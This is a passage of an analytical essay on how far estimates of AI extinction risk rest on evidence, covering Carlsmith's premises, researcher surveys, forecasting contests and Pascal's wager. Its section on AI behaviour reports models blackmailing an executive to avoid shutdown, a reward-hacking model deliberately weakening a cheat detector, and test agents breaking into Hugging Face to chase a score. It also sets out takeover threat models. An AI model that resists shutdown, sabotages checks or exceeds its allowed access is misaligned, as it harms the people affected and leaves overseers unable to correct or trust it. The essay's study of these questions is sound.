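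Supporters also claim credit for predicting that AI would cheat to get a higher score. A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues pointed out that engineers already knew about this. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. The cheating is still evidence that goals are hard to specify, but it doesn't show that people who predict extinction have special insight, because engineers without such fears expected it too.

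### Versions that no result can count against

A version of the argument with a date is easy to falsify. If the AI Futures Project says that an AI able to match a laboratory's staff will arrive in 2027, and none has appeared by 2028, the forecast has failed. That would not refute the claim that such an AI will arrive eventually. Another falsifiable claim is that present training methods tend to produce systems that deceive people and resist correction. This claim is more useful because researchers can test it without waiting for a disaster. If increasingly capable models kept accepting correction, even when they had a real chance to avoid it, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

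The claim that a superintelligence will turn on us once it can win is harder to test. Evidence about the earlier steps can make it more or less plausible, but no experiment on a weaker system can refute it. The opposite claim, that a system able to win will leave us alone, has the same problem. If both theories make the same predictions up to the moment of danger, it is inconsistent to dismiss one as unfalsifiable and treat the other as established. People then have to rely on their starting estimates and the quality of each side's reasoning, which would rarely justify a chance of doom near the 99 per cent that Longterm Wiki attributes to Yudkowsky.

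Some people treat every bad act by an AI as a sign of its true nature and every good act as a disguise. No result can count against that belief, so anyone who holds it can fairly be accused of fideism, or relying on faith rather than evidence. The same is true of some optimists, who regard each good act as proof that AI is safe and each bad one as a fault that engineers will soon fix. Either group could answer the charge by saying, before the next model comes out, what result would change their minds.

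## What estimates of AI risk rest on

People who take the AI risk argument seriously often answer the comparison with religion by saying that their estimates come from evidence and models, whereas prophets had only scripture and visions. The published figures have four main kinds of support: arguments broken into steps, surveys of researchers, forecasting contests, and the behaviour of existing AI systems. Other people can inspect all of these in a way they cannot inspect a vision. But it takes a good deal of guesswork to get from them to a number such as 10 per cent.

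### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first circulated in April 2021. He relied less than earlier writers on a sudden leap in machine intelligence or a single system dominating the world, so his argument mostly lacks the abrupt break in history that critics compare to the Second Coming. He considered the period up to 2070 and gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

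| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its own position, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. | 40% | 21% |
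| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, over a trillion dollars' worth. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He kept the same argument but changed the probabilities he gave its premises, and small changes in those can make a large difference to the total. If a reader today thinks recent progress has made the first two premises each 95 per cent likely and keeps his other original figures, the total rises to about 9 per cent, although she is no more pessimistic about how AI will behave. If she starts again from his original figures and raises both of the 40 per cent ones to 70, the total is 16 per cent, and if she lowers both to 10, it is 0.3 per cent. Carlsmith asked several reviewers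 for their own estimates, which ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

Some critics think a chain of premises this long should make people less worried, because one false premise breaks it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote a critic who says that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI already does harm and gets more dangerous as it improves. But the critic was talking about the apocalypse, not harm in general. A better reply is that a false premise blocks only this route to catastrophe, and there may be others, such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design.

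Breaking an argument into steps can also produce a low estimate by itself. Ten steps that each seem 80 per cent likely multiply to about 11 per cent. If someone splits each step in two and still gives every one 80 per cent, because a higher figure feels rash, the total falls without any new evidence to about 1 per cent.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that an average is misleading when the inputs might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks it is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

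Carlsmith's figures can illustrate how such a gap arises. Suppose each of his two 40 per cent figures is the average of two equally likely values, 1 per cent and 79 per cent. If the two figures are independent, there is a one in four chance that both are high, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Otherwise the risk is a quarter of 1 per cent or less. The average risk is still 5 per cent. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should normally use that average, but she should also know that we are probably in one of the safer cases. If the facts that make AI hard to align also make it hard to stop, the two high values will tend to occur together. If they always do, the average risk doubles to 10 per cent.

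So the multiplication is a model only in a limited sense, because all its inputs are one person's opinions. It can still help two people find where they disagree, which believers and unbelievers in the Rapture would have trouble doing. For example, two people whose estimates are 0.3 per cent and 16 per cent can compare their tables and discover that they agree about what engineers will build but disagree about whether anyone can control it.

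### What surveys of AI researchers measure

A survey collects the opinions of many people who know the field instead of relying on one person's. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, a group called AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published their work, and it released the most recent answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after dropping those from people it had invited by mistake.

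The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in the latest survey. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

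The survey's most obvious weakness is that only about a tenth of the people invited took part. If half of those who took part put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the survey by itself shows only that about one in twenty of those invited holds that view. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the doomers' point of view. If other sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

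AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons to think that this bias is small:

- The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have known what they were declining.
- About 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. If sceptics were put off by questions about extinction, more of them should have given up on reaching those questions.
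- Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent in 2023.

The last reason is the strongest, because people who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to have joined a survey to publicise it. But it also means that a typical answer of 5 per cent came from someone who had hardly thought about the question. AI Impacts found that people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

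The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the response rate. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which researchers first told people the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to express the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who were not prompted this way. Grace replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would have written 0 or 1 per cent rather than 5. That seems right for many respondents, but a result that extreme is a reason to be wary of treating a survey percentage as a considered belief.

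The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when the question specified that people would lose control of AI. Catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than catastrophe from any cause. The two questions went to different people, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not in any one person's. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098.

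In another large survey, by a team at University College London, only 3 per cent of over 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with taking the risk seriously, because a person can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. Similarly, 83 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents in 2024 thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

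A smaller poll shows the same spread. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others said the evidence was very weak, and others said nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

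The surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself. Researchers know more than most people about how AI works, but that does not make them good at predicting how it will affect the world.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Skill at prediction is measurable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months, specialists in various dangers argued with "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Each side had a financial incentive to persuade the other.

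Few people changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

There are reasons to side with either group. Superforecasters have a record of good predictions and no career in AI safety to protect. But they earned that record mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or so, and the AI experts knew more about AI. When the institute checked some of the tournament's shorter-term questions in 2025, it reported that the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI did reach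 the gold-medal standard. Both groups had underestimated it, but the experts' smaller error is a reason to trust them somewhat more about how fast AI will improve. It is little help in judging which group is right about whether a more capable AI would kill everyone.

In 2025 the institute began a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for specific predictions and checks them as they come due. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10 per cent for the median member of the public. But the experts also expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, so they aren't just repeating what those companies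 tell investors.

In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population. In an article that Insider.gr carries in Greek, Bloomberg calls the institute's polls the best attempt it knows of to answer whether AI will kill us all. Bloomberg's own answer is that nobody knows, and its next best answer is that AI probably won't, though the odds remain disturbingly high.

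Estimates of AI risk cover outcomes of very different severity, though reports often compare them as if they measured the same thing. Killing a tenth of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, but billions of people would survive it. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina caused, was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates are less alarming than they sound beside the tournament's.

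| Who gave the estimate | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | AI takes power from humanity permanently | 2070 | About 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power | No deadline | Median 10% |
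| 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is the boldest in the table, because it names the worst outcome and allows only ten years for it.

### What AI systems have done

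Opinions about AI risk would deserve more weight if they were based on how AI systems behave. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined premises close to Carlsmith's. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a system seeking power because its goals were misaligned. Researchers have since found behaviour closer to that kind of power-seeking.

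In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 language models from several companies the job of managing email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, a model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek did so in most of theirs. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid the shutdown, so these percentages do not predict how often a model would do this in a real office. Claude blackmailed the executive more often when it wrote that it thought the situation was real than when it wrote that it was probably in a test. That makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

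Later that year another team at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to cheat. The researchers told a model about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the team asked it to help write a program for detecting cheats, it deliberately made the program less effective in about 12 per cent of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

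The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not studying misbehaviour. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation*, which found that about 700 of the 1,200 or so agents had joined in and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report, also from August. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr.

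This episode is better evidence than a staged test in one respect, because nobody designed it to bring out bad behaviour. It shows that a leading laboratory can lose track of what hundreds of its agents are doing for more than a week. But the agents' aims were limited. They were already in a hacking exercise and seem to have been pursuing a better score. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says they broke into another company "to solve a problem".

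AI agents also carry out an enormous number of tasks, and the public tends to hear only about the ones that go wrong. The July attack shows that such a thing can happen, but estimating how often would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without incident.

### No base rate and no tested model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think none of this can justify a probability of extinction. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

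A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does to price car insurance. People have tried this for AI, using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids, which are an extinction risk. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and from those they can calculate how often a large one should occur. They can also calculate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. Asteroids obey known physical laws, but the danger from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies decide to do, and there is no accepted theory of either.

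A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can only offer her own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities reached this way "feelings dressed up as numbers". They imagine announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would want to see their evidence, and the two think people have forgotten to ask for it in the case of AI.

We can't tell from a forecaster's good record on other questions whether she exaggerates very small risks. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises each forecast by the square of its error. If she says 1 per cent when the true chance is one in a million, and the event does not happen, her penalty is about 0.0001. If she gives 70 per cent to an ordinary event that does happen, her penalty is 0.09, which is 900 times as much, so the exaggeration is hard to detect in her overall score. Narayanan and Kapoor work through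 an example in which it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than someone who judged tiny risks correctly.

They also suspect that the errors are mostly in one direction. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Later forecasters can then aim for the published medians. In an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, given the AI Impacts question, produced a median answer of 10 per cent, with nine out of ten answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The models were presumably trained on the published polls, so their agreement adds no new evidence. The same is true of a person who has read that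 experts say 10 per cent and repeats the figure.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe accept much of this. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton says of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He also thinks 10 per cent is not unreasonable. The two statements are consistent only if he meant that the evidence doesn't rule out 10 per cent, and it doesn't rule out 1 per cent either.

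Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She says that everyone makes forecasts about AI, whether or not they use numbers, and that calling a risk "negligible", as Narayanan and Kapoor do, is a vaguer forecast. AI Impacts similarly argues that governments are betting on how dangerous a technology is whether they regulate it or leave it alone, and that somebody has to guess if there is no reliable model.

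Numbers also make it possible to catch inconsistencies that no one could notice if a risk were only called "negligible". Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. Multiplying the last two figures gives a chance of catastrophe of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times his stated total. He must either raise his estimate now or admit that the attack would worry him less than he claims.

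Hickman's main example of a useful forecast is less convincing. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was impressive, but forecasters could draw on hundreds of past invasions and satellite images of the troops, and everyone learned the outcome within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still say that forecasts of extinction have none of these advantages.

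She is more persuasive about shorter-term questions. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we have a reason to doubt them when they say it will soon stop improving. Track records like this help us judge how well people understand the early steps of the argument, but not the last ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can defend an estimate of 10 per cent over one of 2 per cent. A government that would ban a technology at 10 per cent and permit it at 2 should not base the decision on these numbers, especially since it would have to justify that decision to the people it hurts. But their objection applies equally to an estimate of one in a million. Without past cases or theory to go on, a policymaker can no more assume that the risk is tiny than that it is large.

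This means the defence against the religion comparison only partly holds. The estimates come from people's judgment of arguments, and some premises of those arguments now have evidence behind them. Saying that the estimates come from models is an exaggeration if it means anything like the models astronomers have for asteroids. Juries also judge from incomplete evidence, and we do not usually call that faith. Belief in an estimate begins to look more like faith when someone repeats the number and cannot say what it depends on.

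### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Carlsmith's table can be used to estimate roughly how much the recent incidents can prove. Suppose they made it certain that aligned systems are much harder to build and that some misaligned systems will seek power and do a trillion dollars' worth of damage. That would be a very generous reading of a blackmail experiment and an attack on one company. With his other figures unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be about 20 per cent. Most of the uncertainty would remain, all of it about matters on which the incidents have little bearing.

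*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps of the AI risk argument, from badly specified goals to a superintelligence that can defeat any attempt to stop it. Most of those steps go beyond anything observed so far, and a person who reasons from the July attack to extinction has to make several assumptions.

She has to assume that the faults will persist as AI improves. Developers repair many of them, sometimes easily, as when Anthropic changed what it told the model that cheated. The incidents so far do not show whether such repairs will keep working.

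She also has to assume that AI systems will have aims that outlast a single task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently after a good test score, and a system that aims only for a good score has little reason to keep acting once the test is over. This could change as companies build agents that run for months and remember what they were doing, because such agents would have much more reason to protect their plans.

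The estimates also depend on whether such a system could win. Defeating every government and army, along with whatever other AI systems they have on their side, is much harder than breaking into a company. Pessimists assume that the superintelligence would be so far ahead that human resistance would make no difference, an assumption that no experiment on current models can confirm.

A catastrophe might also require many copies to fail at once. The attack in July is some evidence that this can happen, since hundreds of agents cooperated without anyone telling them to. But around 500 of the 1,200 did not take part, which suggests that a fault in one system need not lead every copy to join a revolt.

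A catastrophe would also require people to keep building AI despite the warnings. Insider.gr reports that after this summer's incidents, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down, and Dario Amodei publicly called for slower development. If companies slow down, the incidents will have made a catastrophe less likely, but the warnings will have done little good if each company waits for the others.

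Some routes to disaster need fewer of these assumptions. Swoboda and colleagues describe an AI system designed to find medicines, which researchers showed in 2022 could just as easily propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. A person could misuse a system like that even if it did exactly what it was told. In Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a report on a small poll of 103 AI researchers, 38 per cent chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. But chemical weapons kill people in particular places, and even an engineered disease would have to reach remote islands and get past every quarantine to kill everyone. The misuse route requires no assumptions about an AI system's goals, but it depends more on how much damage a few people could do.

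Finally, people might lose control to AI and still survive for centuries, much as other animals survive under us, some comfortably but many not. Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe in itself, and most people would probably agree. But AI Impacts admits that it does not know how many of its respondents had extinction in mind, and some wrote in other disasters. A headline that reports their 10 per cent as the chance that AI will kill us all adds an assumption that many of them may not have made.

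## The comparison with Pascal's wager

Nobody can show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent rather than 2. Some critics suspect that the difference doesn't matter to people who fear AI, because they multiply the chance by a loss so large that they would reach the same conclusion whatever the chance was. Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God in much the same way, and philosophers have criticised his argument since the eighteenth century.

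### How the wager works

Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. He thought reason could not settle the question, so he asked which side a sensible gambler would take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets his reasoning out as a table of choices and results, which in simplified form looks like this:

| Choice | If God exists | If God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | An infinite reward | A finite cost, such as some lost pleasures |
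| Live as an unbeliever | A finite result | A finite gain |

To compare the two choices, the gambler works out the expected value of each. She multiplies the value of each result by its probability and adds up the answers. If p is the chance that God exists, the expected value of belief is:

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite number) = ∞

The expected value of belief is infinite whether p, the probability that God exists, is one in two or one in a trillion, as long as it is more than zero. The expected value of unbelief is always finite, so belief is the better choice. The size of p therefore doesn't affect the result, and neither does any evidence that might raise or lower it.

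The best-known objection is that other gods could offer the same reward. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way. More rivals are easy to invent, including a god who admits only atheists to heaven. Some of Pascal's defenders answer that when several gods offer an infinite reward, the gambler should pick the most probable one. That is sensible, but she must then examine the evidence for each religion, which the wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

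Another objection is that the wager supports every course of action equally. Suppose someone tosses a coin and becomes a believer only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so her expected reward is as large as it would be if she followed Pascal's advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same is true of someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance that she will end up a believer anyway. Philosophers have proposed better ways to compare infinite rewards, and some of these answer the objection. Other critics say that an infinite reward makes no sense, or that an atheist may reasonably put the chance that God exists at exactly zero.

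### From heaven to future people

The AI risk argument has no infinite reward, but critics see a substitute for it in the number of people who might one day live. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk that multiplies the hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of that value. In warnings of extinction, he says, the exposure is all human life until the sun burns out. He complains that the hazard is much vaguer, since "AI" can mean almost anything. In Philosophy Now's *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben asks how likely AI must be to destroy humanity before the danger outweighs the benefits, and explicitly turns to Pascal for one possible answer.

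Nick Bostrom published the best-known figures in 2013. He assumed that the earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, the number of future lives is:

1,000,000,000 years × 1,000,000,000 people ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶

That is 10 million billion lives. Suppose somebody can cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in 100 million. The expected gain is 100 million lives, so by this reckoning a donor should prefer that tiny reduction to saving a million people for certain.

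Bostrom also gave a much larger figure, 10⁵² lives, for a future in which computers run human minds. He gave this figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and multiplied it by a far smaller reduction in risk. In *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum couldn't reproduce his result. Bostrom's inputs give 10³⁰ lives, but his printed answer amounts to 10²⁰. The conclusion was the same despite an error of a factor of ten billion, so it can hardly depend on careful estimates.

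The smaller figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that people who survive AI will survive everything else for a billion years. If every century brought a 1 per cent chance of extinction from some cause, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average. With a billion people alive at a time, there would be 100 billion future lives, one 100,000th of Bostrom's figure.

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, so he did not think the danger was tiny. His sums estimated how much a small reduction in the danger would be worth. But a reader who accepts them has little reason to ask whether the danger is large, which reminds critics of Pascal.

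### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the trouble with Pascal's argument remains even when the payoffs are large but finite. His post, *Pascal's Mugging*, gave the problem its name, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Multiplying that number by the probability gives an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

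Early in the dialogue, when the mugger offers him 2,000 times his money, Pascal objects that bigger promises are less believable. But Yudkowsky pointed out that a promise can grow faster than its probability shrinks. Mathematicians can write, in a few symbols, a number too large to express even as a tower of seven trillion exponents. On some formal accounts of probability, a theory is less likely the longer its description is, and a threat to kill that many people takes few words to describe. The threat may therefore be extremely improbable, but not improbable enough to offset the number of deaths.

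This is a serious problem because expected value is usually a good guide. Insurers use it to set prices, and doctors can use it to decide whether an operation is worth the risk. But someone who followed the rule exactly would give money to anyone who could name a big enough number. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the AI risk argument, named this fallacy, and critics accuse him of committing it. He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI programmed to follow the calculation would pay a mugger whom a person would laugh at.

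Philosophers have since found a version without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, appealing to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the long-term future of humanity. One way to resist him is to use the rival-gods objection again. Refusing could also improve the distant future by some unknown chain of events, and without a reason to favour either choice, the two possibilities cancel out.

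### Roko's basilisk

The closest thing to Pascal's wager in discussions of AI is Roko's basilisk, an imagined superintelligence that torments copies of people who knew about it but did not help build it. Beth Singler, who announced her study of the basilisk in *Don't Read This Post* (2016), reported that some members of the LessWrong forum dismissed it as bad reasoning, and others as a reworking of Pascal's wager or an attempt to encourage donations to AI safety.

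In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), Singler was interested in how people who contrast their own rationality with religion could produce such a religious idea. She did not try to decide whether the argument worked. She told Last Word on Nothing, in *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, that "this explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes."

Diderot's objection to Pascal also applies to the basilisk, since a future machine might just as well punish the people who did help to build it. The basilisk is also marginal to the argument about AI risk, and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate doesn't depend on it. The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* moves within a few sentences from Pascal to the basilisk and then to the heads of AI companies, which gives the basilisk more importance than it has.

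### Eighty million expected deaths

People who worry about AI can reply that their argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes, tiny probabilities or counting future people. About 8 billion people are alive now. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill them all, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. That figure is an average over a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everyone does.

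Ozy Brennan, who also criticised the TESCREAL bundle, argues in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that worry about AI doesn't depend on a tiny probability. Brennan has asked people who work in AI safety how likely they think extinction is in the next decade, and they say 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. None of them gives odds of one in a sextillion and then appeals to the septillions of people who might live later. Brennan thinks their estimates are too high and suggests 1 per cent, which is still an ordinary probability, about the share of people who have red hair.

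Societies take precautions against much smaller risks. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can fly on the remaining engine, and pilots practise for engine failure in simulators, although it causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A 1 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the regulators' benchmark, and core damage usually kills few people or none.

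But even when a risk is large, trying to reduce it can be a Pascal's mugging. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that a decision should depend on the chance that a particular action will prevent the disaster. If an asteroid were certain to hit the earth tomorrow, throwing a stone at it would still be pointless.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the action. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each of them lowers it by one in a million on average, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation, even counting only people alive today. It would be odd to call each worker the victim of a mugging when the whole project is clearly worthwhile. We don't say that about voters, whose chance of deciding a national election can be smaller still. But this argument fails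 if the 10,000 achieve nothing together.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman made a similar bet in 2026 when he announced, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. According to *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), Tsimerman thinks the effort would be worthwhile if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, which would save more than 8 million lives in expectation. His multiplication is correct, but it is hard to know whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, or at all.

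### Whether the 1 per cent deserves trust

The reply about 80 million deaths works only if the 1 per cent estimate deserves some trust. We know how many people have red hair from counts, and engineers know how often jet engines fail from millions of flights, but we have no comparable data on extinctions caused by AI. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. If astronomers could show from good data that a tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should take the figure seriously. The commenter thinks a bet is Pascalian when its probability is more or less made up and so could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

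Brennan's own figure is open to this objection, since Brennan describes it as the number to pick with "a gun to my head". Bostrom's mugger similarly gets Pascal to admit that the magic is possible, then asks, "how low a probability exactly?" Any number Pascal names will be large enough for the mugger's purposes. A person who says 1 per cent because zero sounds arrogant is being polite rather than estimating the risk, so we shouldn't multiply her figure by 8 billion.

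Another commenter noticed the same trick in school debates. One speaker claims that a policy has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Her opponent takes a minute to show that 0.1 per cent is more reasonable, and another minute to get it down to 0.01 per cent. Time runs out, and the first speaker says that even a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe is terrible. A fair judge would notice that the estimate kept falling and guess where it would have ended up with more time.

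*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* takes a more sceptical view, arguing that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. That can't mean exactly zero, because no evidence could then raise the estimate, not even an AI taking over the power stations.

A better way to express distrust is to discount the estimate. A listener might give the reasoning behind the 1 per cent a one in ten chance of being sound, and treat the danger as negligible if it isn't. Her expected death toll then falls from 80 million to 8 million. With one chance in 10,000, it falls to 8,000. How far she should discount depends on the evidence for each step in the reasoning. Some of the steps have evidence that the mugger's claim to magic lacks, such as tests in which AI systems resisted shutdown.

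AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* asks critics to give any good reason they have for thinking an AI catastrophe is extremely improbable. This is a fair request, because calling the fear a Pascal's wager assumes that the probability is tiny or has no support, which is the point in dispute.

### Which arguments for AI safety share the fault

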